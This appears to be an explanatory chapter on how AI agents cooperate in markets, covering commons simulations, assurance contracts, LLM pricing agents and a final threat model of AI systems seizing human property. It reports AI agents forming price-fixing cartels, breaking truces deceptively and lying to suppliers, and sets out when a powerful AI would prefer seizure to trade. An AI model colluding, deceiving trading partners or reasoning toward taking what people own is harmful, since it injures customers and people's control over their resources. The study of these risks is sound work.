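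Coase compared the market with putting all the activities under one owner and with regulation, and that comparison still applies. The data centre could buy the five houses, or the council could measure noise and set a separate limit for each street. AI would make both of these easier too, and Krier himself expects agents to give governments much more detailed information about what residents want. To replace a rule, AI bargaining would have to work better than the rule would once AI had improved it.

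A sensible compromise would keep the night-time ban and let the neighbours sell exemptions from it. If the talks fail, the ban stands and the neighbours are no worse off than they are today. An exemption could require everyone's consent if there are five neighbours, but among five thousand someone would almost certainly refuse, so a majority or an elected council would have to sell the exemption and divide the money. Residents who opposed the sale would then have to live with the noise in return for a payment they never agreed to.

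## Can agents look after shared resources without a ruler?

A noisy data centre harms its neighbours without being harmed by them. But suppose ten companies run data centres on the same river plain and cool them with groundwater from beneath it. They all harm one another by pumping.

The groundwater is a *common resource* because it is hard to keep anyone from using it, and what one company takes is gone for the others. A dike around the plain would be a *public good*. It would be just as hard to exclude a company from its protection, but protecting one company would not leave less protection for the others. The risk is that people overuse a common resource and that nobody pays for a public good.

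Suppose ten companies pump from the same groundwater. Taking an extra tanker of water a day saves a company 10 but lowers the water table, which raises pumping costs by 2 for each of the ten. The company therefore gains 8 from the extra water, whatever the others do. If all ten take it, each saves 10 but pays 20 more for pumping, so each ends up 10 worse off.

The dike's upkeep creates the same problem in reverse. Every 10 that a company spends on repairs prevents flood damage worth 2 to each of the ten. Paying leaves that company 8 worse off, but if all ten pay, each is 10 better off. Economists use the term *free-riding* for enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay. Both cases are social dilemmas with ten players instead of two.

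In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who ruin an open pasture in this way. Many policymakers treated his description as a law of nature and concluded that governments had to step in.

### What Ostrom found among fishers and farmers

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom checked whether real users of common resources were as helpless as Hardin's herders. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to study 44 groups of coastal fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Farmers managed 25 of the irrigation systems, and 18 of these performed well. Three-quarters of the fishing groups had made their own rules about who could fish where, and how. In a later study of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmers generally grew more rice and shared water more equally in the systems they ran themselves than in those the government ran.

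The groups talked, watched each other and punished small offences lightly. None of them used grim trigger, the permanent retaliation that many theoretical models rely on.

Laboratory experiments supported the field studies. Groups of eight people earned the most if they put 36 tokens in total into a shared resource, while a group of selfish players would put in 64. Groups that couldn't talk put in even more. When the experimenters introduced fines without letting people talk, players fined each other so often that the cost outweighed the benefit. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum.

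Ostrom first looked for specific rules that worked everywhere, but gave up because successful groups had very different rules. She then listed eight broader features that long-lived arrangements shared and failed ones lacked.

| Function | What long-lived groups had | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Hard, because owners can create and delete agents at will |
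| Rule-making (two principles) | Rules suit local conditions and match costs to benefits; most people affected can help change them | Possible, but one owner's copies could outvote everyone |
| Monitoring | Users, or people answerable to them, watch the resource and each other | Easy where software meters use |
| Graduated penalties | Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | Hard, because a new name brings a clean record |
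| Dispute resolution | Members can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply nearby | Easy for disputes that software can check |
| Outside recognition | The government accepts the group's right to make rules | Depends on the owners' legal position |
| Nesting | Small groups handle local matters within larger ones | Possible, much as among people |

A later review of about 100 studies that tested the principles found that two-thirds supported them. This doesn't prove that adopting the principles makes a group succeed, because members who already trust each other may find it easier both to set up monitoring and to protect their forest.

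Boundaries, graduated penalties and fair votes on the rules all depend on members being identifiable and not changing quickly. Suppose the companies on the plain give a warning for a first offence, then a fine of 10, then a fine of 50. An extra tanker of water is worth 8. If an agent can get a new name for 1 each time it takes one, it only ever receives a warning, and it gains 7 per tanker.

A light first penalty also makes sense only if a first offence does little damage. Villagers can warn a neighbour who took too much water before he does it again, but a fleet of software agents could use up a month's allowance before anybody reads the log. AI agents would therefore need a hard limit on use, with penalties for their owners.

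### AI agents in a shared fishery

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents a problem like Hardin's in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all using the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. Two other versions use the same mathematics, one with a shared pasture and the other with a river that factories pollute.

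Together the five agents can catch 50 tons of fish a month forever, or 10 each. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and double to 80. After the next month, 20 remain and double to 40, and in the third month the fish run out. Each agent has then caught 32 tons, when it could have caught 120 in a year.

A single cheat does better. If one agent takes 20 tons in a month when the others take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 80. To refill it, the group must catch 20 tons less the following month, or 4 tons less each. The cheat gains a net 6 tons (10 − 4), and the others lose 4 tons each.

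Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times across the three versions. GPT-4o sustained the resource for a full year in 8 runs (53.3%), Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main comparison never did, and most destroyed it almost immediately. Even the best models overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk, because they could no longer agree on safe limits, as they had in most conversations.

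The failures seem to come more from miscalculation than from greed. When models had to choose a catch without a group to consult, they chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, and groups lasted longer if their model did better on this test. Groups also survived four months longer on average when the agents' memory included a one-sentence warning that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. But the warning also gives agents the number they had trouble working out.

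In another test, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The number of successful runs fell from 8 to 5. The four could argue with the newcomer, and in one run they persuaded it to take less, but they could not keep it out or fine it.

### Agents that write their own laws

Newer models should find the arithmetic much easier. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and starves if its savings can't cover a shortfall. In some runs, the agents could propose laws, written as short programs. Software tested each proposal and showed the agents its effects, and the proposal took effect if a majority voted for it. Laws could limit catches, impose fines,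 move money or expel members.

The table shows how often, out of 40 runs, the community lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

| Fish supply | Sustainable catch (the five need 35) | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seems to have helped when fish were plentiful, but it made almost no difference when they were scarce. The improvement with plentiful fish could be due to chance, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after a correction for the six comparisons Rehm made.

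In the harshest setting, the lake can feed only four agents (28 ÷ 7), so a community without reserves has to lose a member. Agents recognized this and often proposed expulsions, but then voted against them. Across all three settings, agents passed 35.4% of proposals for catch limits but only 1.6% of expulsions when the preview named the victim. Rehm put one expulsion law to repeated votes. It passed in 8% of votes when the preview named the victim, and in 55% when the removal would only happen in some later crisis. Self-interest also played a part. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for expulsion bills it had proposed 85% of the time when they removed another agent and 3% of the time when they removed itself.

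When Rehm let one agent rule by passing laws alone, the success rate was 15.0%, which is not significantly better than 2.5%. The rate was 27.5% when the models could reason at length, and also when the community started with 100 units in a shared treasury. The treasury could cover the entire shortfall of 7 units per round, which adds up to at most 84 over twelve rounds. Ten of the eleven communities that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members, while every community that succeeded with extended reasoning removed at least one.

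Reasoning helped here, unlike in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods games. Rehm's agents had a stronger reason to think about the group's future because they would starve if the group failed. The results provide little evidence about a commons with one dominant user. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that earlier simulations gave no agent the right to seize everything left in the pool, and introduces a simulation in which an agent has that right.

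### A contract that rewards signing

Catch limits stop agents from taking too much, but building a dike requires agents to pay for it. Suppose the dike costs 100 and is worth 15 to each of the ten companies, or 150 in total.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes two reasons a company might not contribute. It may fear that the others won't pay and its money will go into a dike that is never finished. Or it may expect the others to pay and hope to free-ride. An *assurance contract* removes the fear, because nobody pays unless enough companies sign. If all ten must sign, at 10 each, the contract also removes the chance to free-ride, because the dike won't be built if any company refuses.

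Everyone signing is then an equilibrium in which each company gains 5. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, because a company that expects even one refusal gains nothing by signing and won't sign if it takes any effort.

Tabarrok's solution is a *refund bonus*. If the contract fails, the organiser pays 1 to each company that signed.

| One company's gain | The other nine all sign | At least one other refuses |
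|---|---|---|
| It signs | 15 − 10 = 5 | 1 |
| It refuses | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now a dominant strategy. A company that expects the others to sign will sign to get the dike built, and a company that expects some to refuse will sign to collect the bonus. All ten therefore sign, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. The organiser could charge 14 and make a profit of 40, but Tabarrok expects competing organisers to push the price down to cost.

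Laboratory results are encouraging, though they come mainly from the idea's developers. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says that refund bonuses worked in his experiments with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an earlier experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which refund bonuses increased the supply of public goods.

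The contract depends on the organiser knowing that every company values the dike at more than 10. Suppose one company is on higher ground and values it at 8. The dike is still worth 143 in total. But if this company expects the others to sign, it would lose 2 by signing, so it refuses. The dike doesn't get built, and the organiser owes nine bonuses. Charging this company 7 would persuade it to sign, but once the others hear of the discount, they will claim to be on high ground too.

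Tabarrok also analysed a case in which agents' values for the good are private and spread evenly from zero to some maximum. In a large group, the organiser earns the most by requiring about half the agents to sign, and each agent has about a 50% chance of being willing to. The contract therefore fails about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

In Tabarrok's more encouraging example, 100 agents have values that cluster around an average of 0.5, and he reports a success rate above 99%. That figure appears to be wrong. All 100 agents must sign, and each signs if its value is above 0.243. They all sign about 90% of the time if the spread of 1/12 is a standard deviation, but almost never if it is the variance, as Tabarrok writes.

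The post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts probably can't raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who all value a good above some known minimum. It adds that very capable AI might better predict how much people value a good. An organiser with such predictions could set a suitable price for each company, but could also charge each one nearly all that the dike is worth to it.

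### Why large voluntary groups fail

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, showed that the difficulty goes far beyond one type of contract. Their theorem covers groups in this situation:

- The group must decide yes or no on a project, and everyone has to agree.
- Each member privately knows what a yes is worth to it, and the figure can be negative.
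- The members' values are independent of each other.
- Each member acts in its own interest, and no outsider adds money.

Under mild further conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the project is worth more than it costs.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain why. Members who would gain from the project understate their gains to pay less, and members who would lose exaggerate their losses to get more compensation. The only reason to be honest is that a lie might stop the project. That risk is serious in a group of three, but in a group of three thousand one member's answer hardly ever decides whether the project goes ahead, so nearly everyone is tempted to lie.

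The dike example shows how quickly the chance falls. Suppose the dike's value to each company is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30, and each extra company makes the dike longer, so its cost stays at 10 per company. The table compares how often the dike is worth building with how often it would be built under the best possible voluntary rule.

| Companies | Dike is worth its cost | Best voluntary rule builds it |
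|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 24% |
| 10 | 97% | 8% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 1% |

As in two-party bargaining, the rule has to leave a company with value *v* enough gain to make honesty worthwhile. With values spread evenly from 0 to 30, the most a rule can collect when it builds the dike works out, on average, at

2*v* − 30

from each company. A company's average value is 15, which makes this amount zero. That makes sense, because if the dike always went ahead, every company would claim to value it at nothing. To collect 10 from each, the rule must build the dike only when values are unusually high, so that they average 20 across those occasions (2 × 20 − 30 = 10). Two companies often have values that high. Among twenty, the average is nearly always close to 15.

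The success rate depends heavily on the cost per company. Suppose a flood-warning program costs 100 in total, however many companies copy it. The best voluntary rule then succeeds 8% of the time with ten companies, 64% with a hundred and 91% with a thousand. In a large group, each company has to pay so little that even a small chance of deciding the outcome is reason enough to contribute. Large groups of AI agents may therefore have less trouble funding shared software than funding dikes or paying thousands of residents to accept a factory.

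Having members with related values doesn't necessarily help either. Lehrer and Neeman study rules that treat all members alike, and allow each member's value to be closely related to its neighbours' values. As the group grows, the outcome stops depending on what anyone wants. Either nothing changes or the rule forces some members to accept a loss.

An oil field is a shared resource when several companies drill into it. The companies race to pump out the oil, even though they agree it would be better to run the field as one unit. Americans discovered oil in 1859, yet as late as 1975 up to 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not fully under joint management.

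This problem is the strongest theoretical limit on voluntary cooperation among many agents, because it remains even when the members are perfectly rational, can communicate without effort and have every promise enforced. More intelligent agents would only be better at working out when to lie. Krier's coalition of ten thousand residents would face this problem. A market for server hours avoids it because a buyer who bids too low gets no server time.

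### What taxes and compulsory membership change

A tax removes the right to refuse. If every company on the plain must pay 10, the authority builds the dike whenever it judges the project worthwhile. On average, a third of the companies value the dike at less than 10 and are left worse off, which violates their participation constraint.

When members can be forced to pay, the size of the group becomes an advantage. According to *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015), a large economy can provide public goods efficiently and balance the budget, because no individual can affect the outcome alone. If a company must pay 10 whatever it says and its answer can't change the decision, it gains nothing by lying, but it also has little reason to answer carefully. However, an owner who answers through a thousand copies of one agent could affect the outcome.

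Compulsory membership is a milder remedy. Companies could join an association before they know what each project will be worth to them, as two bargainers could with a trading platform, and then pay for whatever the members approve. A typical company would expect to gain 15 − 10 = 5 per project. If membership were voluntary, a company that already knows it is on a hill would stay out, and it would still benefit if the dike kept the roads dry.

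Being able to exclude outsiders helps the association. Tabarrok shows that when only signers can use the good, signing is each party's best choice whatever the others do, even if the contract can take effect without everyone's signature. Unlike the protection of a dike, access to a flood forecast is easy to deny to a company's agents. Excluding companies wastes some of the forecast's value, because letting one more company read it would cost nothing.

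Ostrom's groups had advantages that thousands of agents that don't know one another would lack. Many of the groups were small, and people who had farmed side by side for decades knew roughly how much water each needed. The groups managed without an outside ruler, but their rules were compulsory, and a farmer who disliked his share of the water had to accept it or face a penalty.

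## When does cooperation among agents harm everyone else?

Five fishing crews can prevent overfishing in their lake by agreeing to catch less. If they are the only crews in the area, smaller catches also raise the price their customers pay for fish. When the lake is in no danger and the crews limit their catch only to raise the price, they are colluding. *Collusion* is cooperation among some agents that benefits them at the expense of others. Even if every crew joined freely and kept its promises, the customers did not agree to the higher price.

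Sellers sometimes collude by meeting in secret and agreeing on a price, which competition law in most countries forbids. They can also keep prices high just by watching and reacting to each other's prices, which economists call *tacit* collusion. Pricing software could make tacit collusion more common, because it can detect a rival's price change and respond within seconds.

### How two sellers keep a price high

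*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments in a market with two firms whose products cost $1 each to supply. The table applies the paper's demand formula to three pairs of prices.

| Prices | Firm A's profit per period | Firm B's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.20 | $22.20 |
| Both charge $1.93 | $33.70 | $33.70 |
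| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.93 | $41.30 | $19.80 |

At $1.47, neither firm gains by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. At $1.93, the two firms together earn as much as a monopolist that owned both. Each could then earn more by undercutting the other, so the firms face a social dilemma.

Repeated dealing can solve it, just as it did for the two dealers who exchanged bags. Suppose each firm uses grim trigger, charging $1.93 until the other undercuts it and $1.47 from then on. The same condition on *d*, the weight of the next period, becomes

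*d* ≥ (41.3 − 33.7)/(41.3 − 22.2) = 0.40

The dealers needed 0.5, so the firms can sustain this high price more easily than the dealers could sustain honesty. But the dealers' cooperation hurt nobody else. When the price rises from $1.47 to $1.93, the firms together gain about $23 per period and their customers lose about $39. The $16 difference is surplus from sales that no longer happen, because unit sales fall from 94 to 73.

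Fast pricing software makes undercutting a rival less attractive. A shop that undercuts its rival on Tuesday gets nearly a week of extra sales if the rival changes prices only on Mondays, but only about a minute if the rival's software responds within a minute.

Contracts and mediators can support a cartel too. Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so human cartels have had to rely largely on threats like the one above. Two AI agents could instead each place a deposit with a program that pays it to the other agent if they undercut the agreed price. The program can enforce a promise to overcharge for a dataset just as it can enforce a promise to deliver one, so whoever runs it has to consider the effect on outsiders.

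### Programs that learn to overcharge

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) were the first to show clearly that pricing programs can learn this behaviour, using a market that Fish and colleagues reused. Firms in the 2020 study set prices by *Q-learning*, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and revises its estimates after seeing the result.

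After long training, these programs kept prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several periods and then gradually raised them again. Nobody had designed the programs to punish price cuts. They had learned that cutting prices leads to poor profits later.

There was good reason to doubt that this would happen in real shops, because Q-learning needs a long and expensive training period and a competitor can easily exploit it. Language models have neither drawback, since they are already trained and can handle many situations.

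Fish and colleagues therefore had a separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price. In each of 300 periods, an agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions also told them not to do anything that undermines profitability. The other suggested trying risky or aggressive options and noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Neither version mentioned collusion, yet both led to prices above the competitive level across 21 runs of each. With the first version, prices were much higher and profits came close to those of a monopolist.

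Fish and colleagues also looked for the reason and found that agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether these statements affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price, which shows that the written plans influence what the agents do. But concern about price wars cannot be the whole explanation, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned them.

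GPT-4 is an old model, but Fish and colleagues found that the results held with GPT-5.2 when it reasoned at length. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot that tested the newer GPT-6-Luna in the same market, using the first version of the instructions. Collusion formed in three of five markets, between periods 13 and 23. In the other two, prices stayed above even the monopoly price.

Prices that high also cost the firms money, so a high price isn't always a sign of successful collusion. The model may have started too high and lowered its price slowly. When the researchers replaced one of two colluding firms with a new one, the new firm started near the maximum price in its instructions, and prices rose further.

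Sellers can also raise prices by avoiding each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the markets between them. If one firm sells only tea and the other only coffee, each faces less competition than if both sold both drinks.

### Cartels between vending machines

Agents that can write to each other do not need to rely on hints. The company Andon Labs tests models by having each one run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. In its "arena" games, several models run machines at the same location.

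Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in which the price of bottled water rose to $3, and wrote "my pricing coordination worked!" In June, according to a repost of Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The next Opus model, Opus 5, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games.

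These cartels were not very stable. In a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and could win it the others' customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. When sellers deceive each other in this way, customers can benefit from lower prices.

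Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up the products or setting minimum prices.

Newer models seem less willing to form cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that none of the three models colluded, though they met in only four arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. All three still lied to suppliers, so they don't seem to have become more honest in general. A model that refuses to join a cartel might also keep prices high without communicating, as the agents studied by Fish and colleagues did.

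### What makes collusion harder

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences between sellers bring prices back down. The agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and were instructed to maximise profit over either a long horizon ("patient") or a short one ("myopic").

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
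| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
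| Five patient agents | 3% |

**More sellers.** Five sellers priced almost competitively, but three overcharged more than two did. Competition among three firms would normally push the price lower than competition between two, so a successful cartel of three has more to gain. Larger cartels are also harder to sustain. Under the demand formula of Fish and colleagues, undercutting with five firms roughly doubles a firm's profit, from $17 to $34, and the required *d* rises from 0.40 to 0.62. Patient firms could still meet that condition, so five sellers probably also struggle because they take longer to settle on a price by trial and error.

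An entrant also needs a reason to compete. In a second pilot in *Sticky Collusion*, five buyers and five sellers traded in an auction, and each could trade only one lot an hour. A seller could not win a second customer by undercutting, so sellers had no reason to lower their prices. Sellers whose memory the researchers had wiped still asked the same price as before, after reading the public record of trades.

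**Less communication and less data.** Stopping sellers from writing to each other would have prevented most of the vending cartels, but it would have changed nothing in Fish and colleagues' experiments, where the agents already could not do so. Hiding some price data does more, because a firm cannot punish a rival's price cuts if it cannot see them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, giving one firm less data reduced the overcharge from 22% to 7%. They connect this result to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, because the case targeted information sharing among competitors. A platform could keep sellers' records private and still show current prices to buyers, but a seller could see those prices by sending an agent posing as a buyer.

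Mixing different pricing agents can prevent collusion, but it is not a dependable remedy on its own. Keppo and colleagues found that mixing a language model with Q-learning prevented lasting collusion, while mixing a large and a small version of the same model did not. The larger version led and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues report that their results held even when firms used different pricing agents. A field study by Assad and colleagues, which Keppo and colleagues cite, is consistent with Keppo's results. It found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

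An auditor who searched a company's instructions for the word "collude" would have cleared every firm in the Fish experiments. Running the company's agent in simulated markets to see what prices it reaches would be more useful. Companies can also tell their agents not to collude, and Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini responds to such instructions. But a regulator cannot easily tell which innocent-looking phrases will raise prices.

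Competition law mostly prohibits agreements, so a firm that charges a high price because it expects its rival to do the same has usually broken no law. Lawmakers could tolerate this tacit collusion among human sellers because it is difficult to sustain. If software makes it easy, they may have to judge firms by their prices, which is hard to do fairly because high prices can also come from high costs. When agents do agree on a price, the company using them cannot simply blame them. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

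### When many agents make the same mistake

Agents that do not cooperate can still all make the same mistake at once if they use the same model. Suppose 100 purchasing agents each have a 10% chance of misreading a news story and panic-buying server hours. If their errors are independent, about ten of them panic, and the other 90 can wait until the price falls. If all 100 run on one model and make the same mistakes, the average number of errors is still ten. But usually none of the agents panic, and one time in ten they all do, which causes a crisis.

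Shared errors also undermine Hayek's argument for prices. A rise in the price of tin is informative because it combines what many different people know. When 100 copies of one model bid up the price of server hours, the increase looks like strong evidence of a shortage but reflects a single guess. Other agents may then buy more, which seems to confirm the guess. Different companies' agents may have different private data, which would reduce the problem, but they would still share the model's weaknesses, so a trick that works on one copy will often work on the others.

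The *flash crash* of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly automated trading can turn a large order into a general fall in prices. American share prices were already falling when an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a report by the two American market regulators that September, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

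High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and resold them to each other. That increased the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If they pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, although no additional buyer has appeared.

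The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points that day, much of it within minutes. Some shares traded for a cent. The fall in the futures market stopped after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, which gave other buyers time to come in. Share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon. Researchers still dispute how much the high-frequency traders contributed. A rule that seemed reasonable in a normal market became dangerous in combination with the others, so the crash did not require any program to malfunction.

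Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect something similar in bargaining. If agents that negotiate more often and faster get better deals, every user will want one, leading to *high-frequency negotiation*. The agents would make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise in real time. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, but a crash among shopping and purchasing agents could be harder to undo, because a supplier cannot easily get back a truckload of fish it has already delivered.

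### Should agents have an economy of their own?

One way to limit such damage is to keep the agents' markets apart from everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by their origin and openness. An economy can be *emergent*, growing up as companies adopt agents, or *intentional*, designed by somebody. Its openness ranges from *impermeable* to *permeable*, depending on how much events inside and outside it affect each other.

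| | Open to the human economy (permeable) | Separated from it (impermeable) |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents buy and sell on the existing internet with ordinary money | Agents swap computing credits that shops don't accept |
| **Intentional** | A supervised marketplace where agents trade for real money | A test market with play money |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an emergent and permeable economy, which is practically the same as letting agents join the existing one. They want people to design it deliberately and suggest that agents in high-risk sectors might first have to pass tests in a separate market.

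Separating agents' markets from the human economy could contain both crashes and cheating. Suppose agents trade computing time in a special currency. If an error they share halves the currency's value overnight, their owners can run fewer jobs, but the crash doesn't affect anyone's wages or savings. A seller who cheats can steal the currency but not money from a bank account.

The drawback of sealing the market is that people can benefit from the agents' trades only if something of value leaves it. In the dataset sale, the data firm has to pay its staff, so it needs to exchange its credits for ordinary money. Delays and fees at the exchange would reduce the sale's surplus of 40. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless. As a compromise, they prefer a currency for agents that people can exchange for ordinary money under supervision. The exchange could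 then limit how much moves in an hour, or close during a crash. But closing it is also risky, because traders who expect it to close will rush to get their money out first.

Even this partial separation may be hard to maintain. No single company controls how open the agent economy is, and each has a reason to make an exception for itself. A data firm that accepts dollars will attract more customers than one that accepts only credits, and the risk it adds falls mostly on others. Keeping the market separate is therefore a social dilemma, like paying for the dike. Traders could also set up an unofficial exchange, as players of online games have done with game currencies. If banks then started accepting credits as security for loans, a fall in the credits' value would affect people who had never used an agent.

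A separate currency does not prevent problems caused by shared models. If the same model runs agents inside the market and approves loans at a bank outside it, one mistake can affect both even if no money passes between them. Containing agents that can break into other computers also requires secure systems, which a separate currency does not provide.

Separation seems most practical for testing new agents and for goods that agents use themselves, such as computing time. For ordinary purchases, the emergency controls that stock exchanges use are probably a better model. A marketplace can stay open to people and still pause when prices move too far, limit how much each agent may spend in a minute, and hold large orders until a person approves them. Each of these controls slows down some good deals, but a five-second pause does far less harm than permanent separation.

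## Why would much more powerful AI systems trade instead of taking?

A marketplace can pause trading or cap agents' spending because it controls the software they trade through. Courts and escrow services likewise depend on being able to overrule whoever breaks a promise. If AI systems became much more powerful than people and their governments, nobody could force them to respect human property, so they would do so only if they had their own reasons to.

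Suppose an AI system cares only about its own goals. It will prefer trade if

*T* ≥ *pS* − *C*

Here *T* is what the system expects to gain from future trade with people, *S* is the value of what it could seize, and *p* is the chance that a seizure succeeds. *C* is the expected cost of the conflict, including weapons, damage, and what the system would lose if people defeated it.

| Case | Trade (*T*) | Seizure (*pS* − *C*) | Choice |
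|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 0.5 × 100 − 25 = 25 | Trade |
| Success becomes likelier | 30 | 0.6 × 100 − 25 = 35 | Seize |
| Conflict becomes cheaper | 30 | 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 | Seize |
| People own more | 30 | 0.5 × 120 − 25 = 35 | Seize |
| People become less useful | 20 | 0.5 × 100 − 25 = 25 | Seize |

For a system that is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, the condition becomes *T* ≥ *S*, so trade with people would have to be worth at least as much as everything they own. The system could also trade this year and seize their property next year, when its chances may be better, so peace lasts only if trade remains the better choice at every later date.

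People can avoid a war and still lose most of what they have. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a conflict over resources in which each side has a 50% chance of winning and the fighting destroys 20% of everything. Each side can expect 40% from war (half of the remaining 80%), so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI side instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, it could expect about 90% from fighting, and people could expect about 5%. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful splits to war, but those splits would leave people with only about 5% to 10%. If people had owned half beforehand, giving up most of it to avoid an attack would not be a voluntary exchange.

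### Many AI systems that check one another

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, gives the optimistic case. It starts from the danger of a *singleton*, a single AI system that dominates the world. The mere expectation of one could cause a war, even if such an AI is impossible, because a nuclear-armed government that believes a rival's AI is about to take over has reason to strike first.

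The chapter's alternative starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it combines the knowledge of many people and institutions to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. In this view, civilisation also serves human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. AI systems should therefore join it as new members, and nobody should try to replace it with one well-behaved machine. People would then not need to settle what an AI ought to value, which philosophers have never settled even for humans. An AI that wants ever more resources would do no harm if it could get them only by offering something in return.

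Each part of the proposal changes a term in the inequality. Computer security that holds against attackers of any intelligence would lower *p*, as would setting up machines that can act in the physical world to watch and restrain each other. Rival AI systems would raise *C* by resisting an attacker that might turn on them next. An economy with many specialists would raise *T* because each system could draw on far more skills than its own. A small player in such an economy has an interest in upholding the rules that give it access to everyone else's work.

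The model for this is the United States Constitution, which gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against each other. According to the Foresight Institute, the framers mainly wanted to prevent tyranny and accepted that government would be slower as a result. Designers of a world with advanced AI could also focus on ruling out the worst outcomes.

The chapter acknowledges that the arrangement can break down if one party becomes nearly as powerful as the rest of the world combined. A system with 5% of the world's power faces opponents with 95%, but one with 45% needs only a modest ally to outmatch the rest. The systems must also be independent, so a thousand copies of one model may count as a single party. Whether power will be spread among many independent systems is an empirical question, and the distribution could change quickly if one developer pulls ahead.

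### A coalition against people

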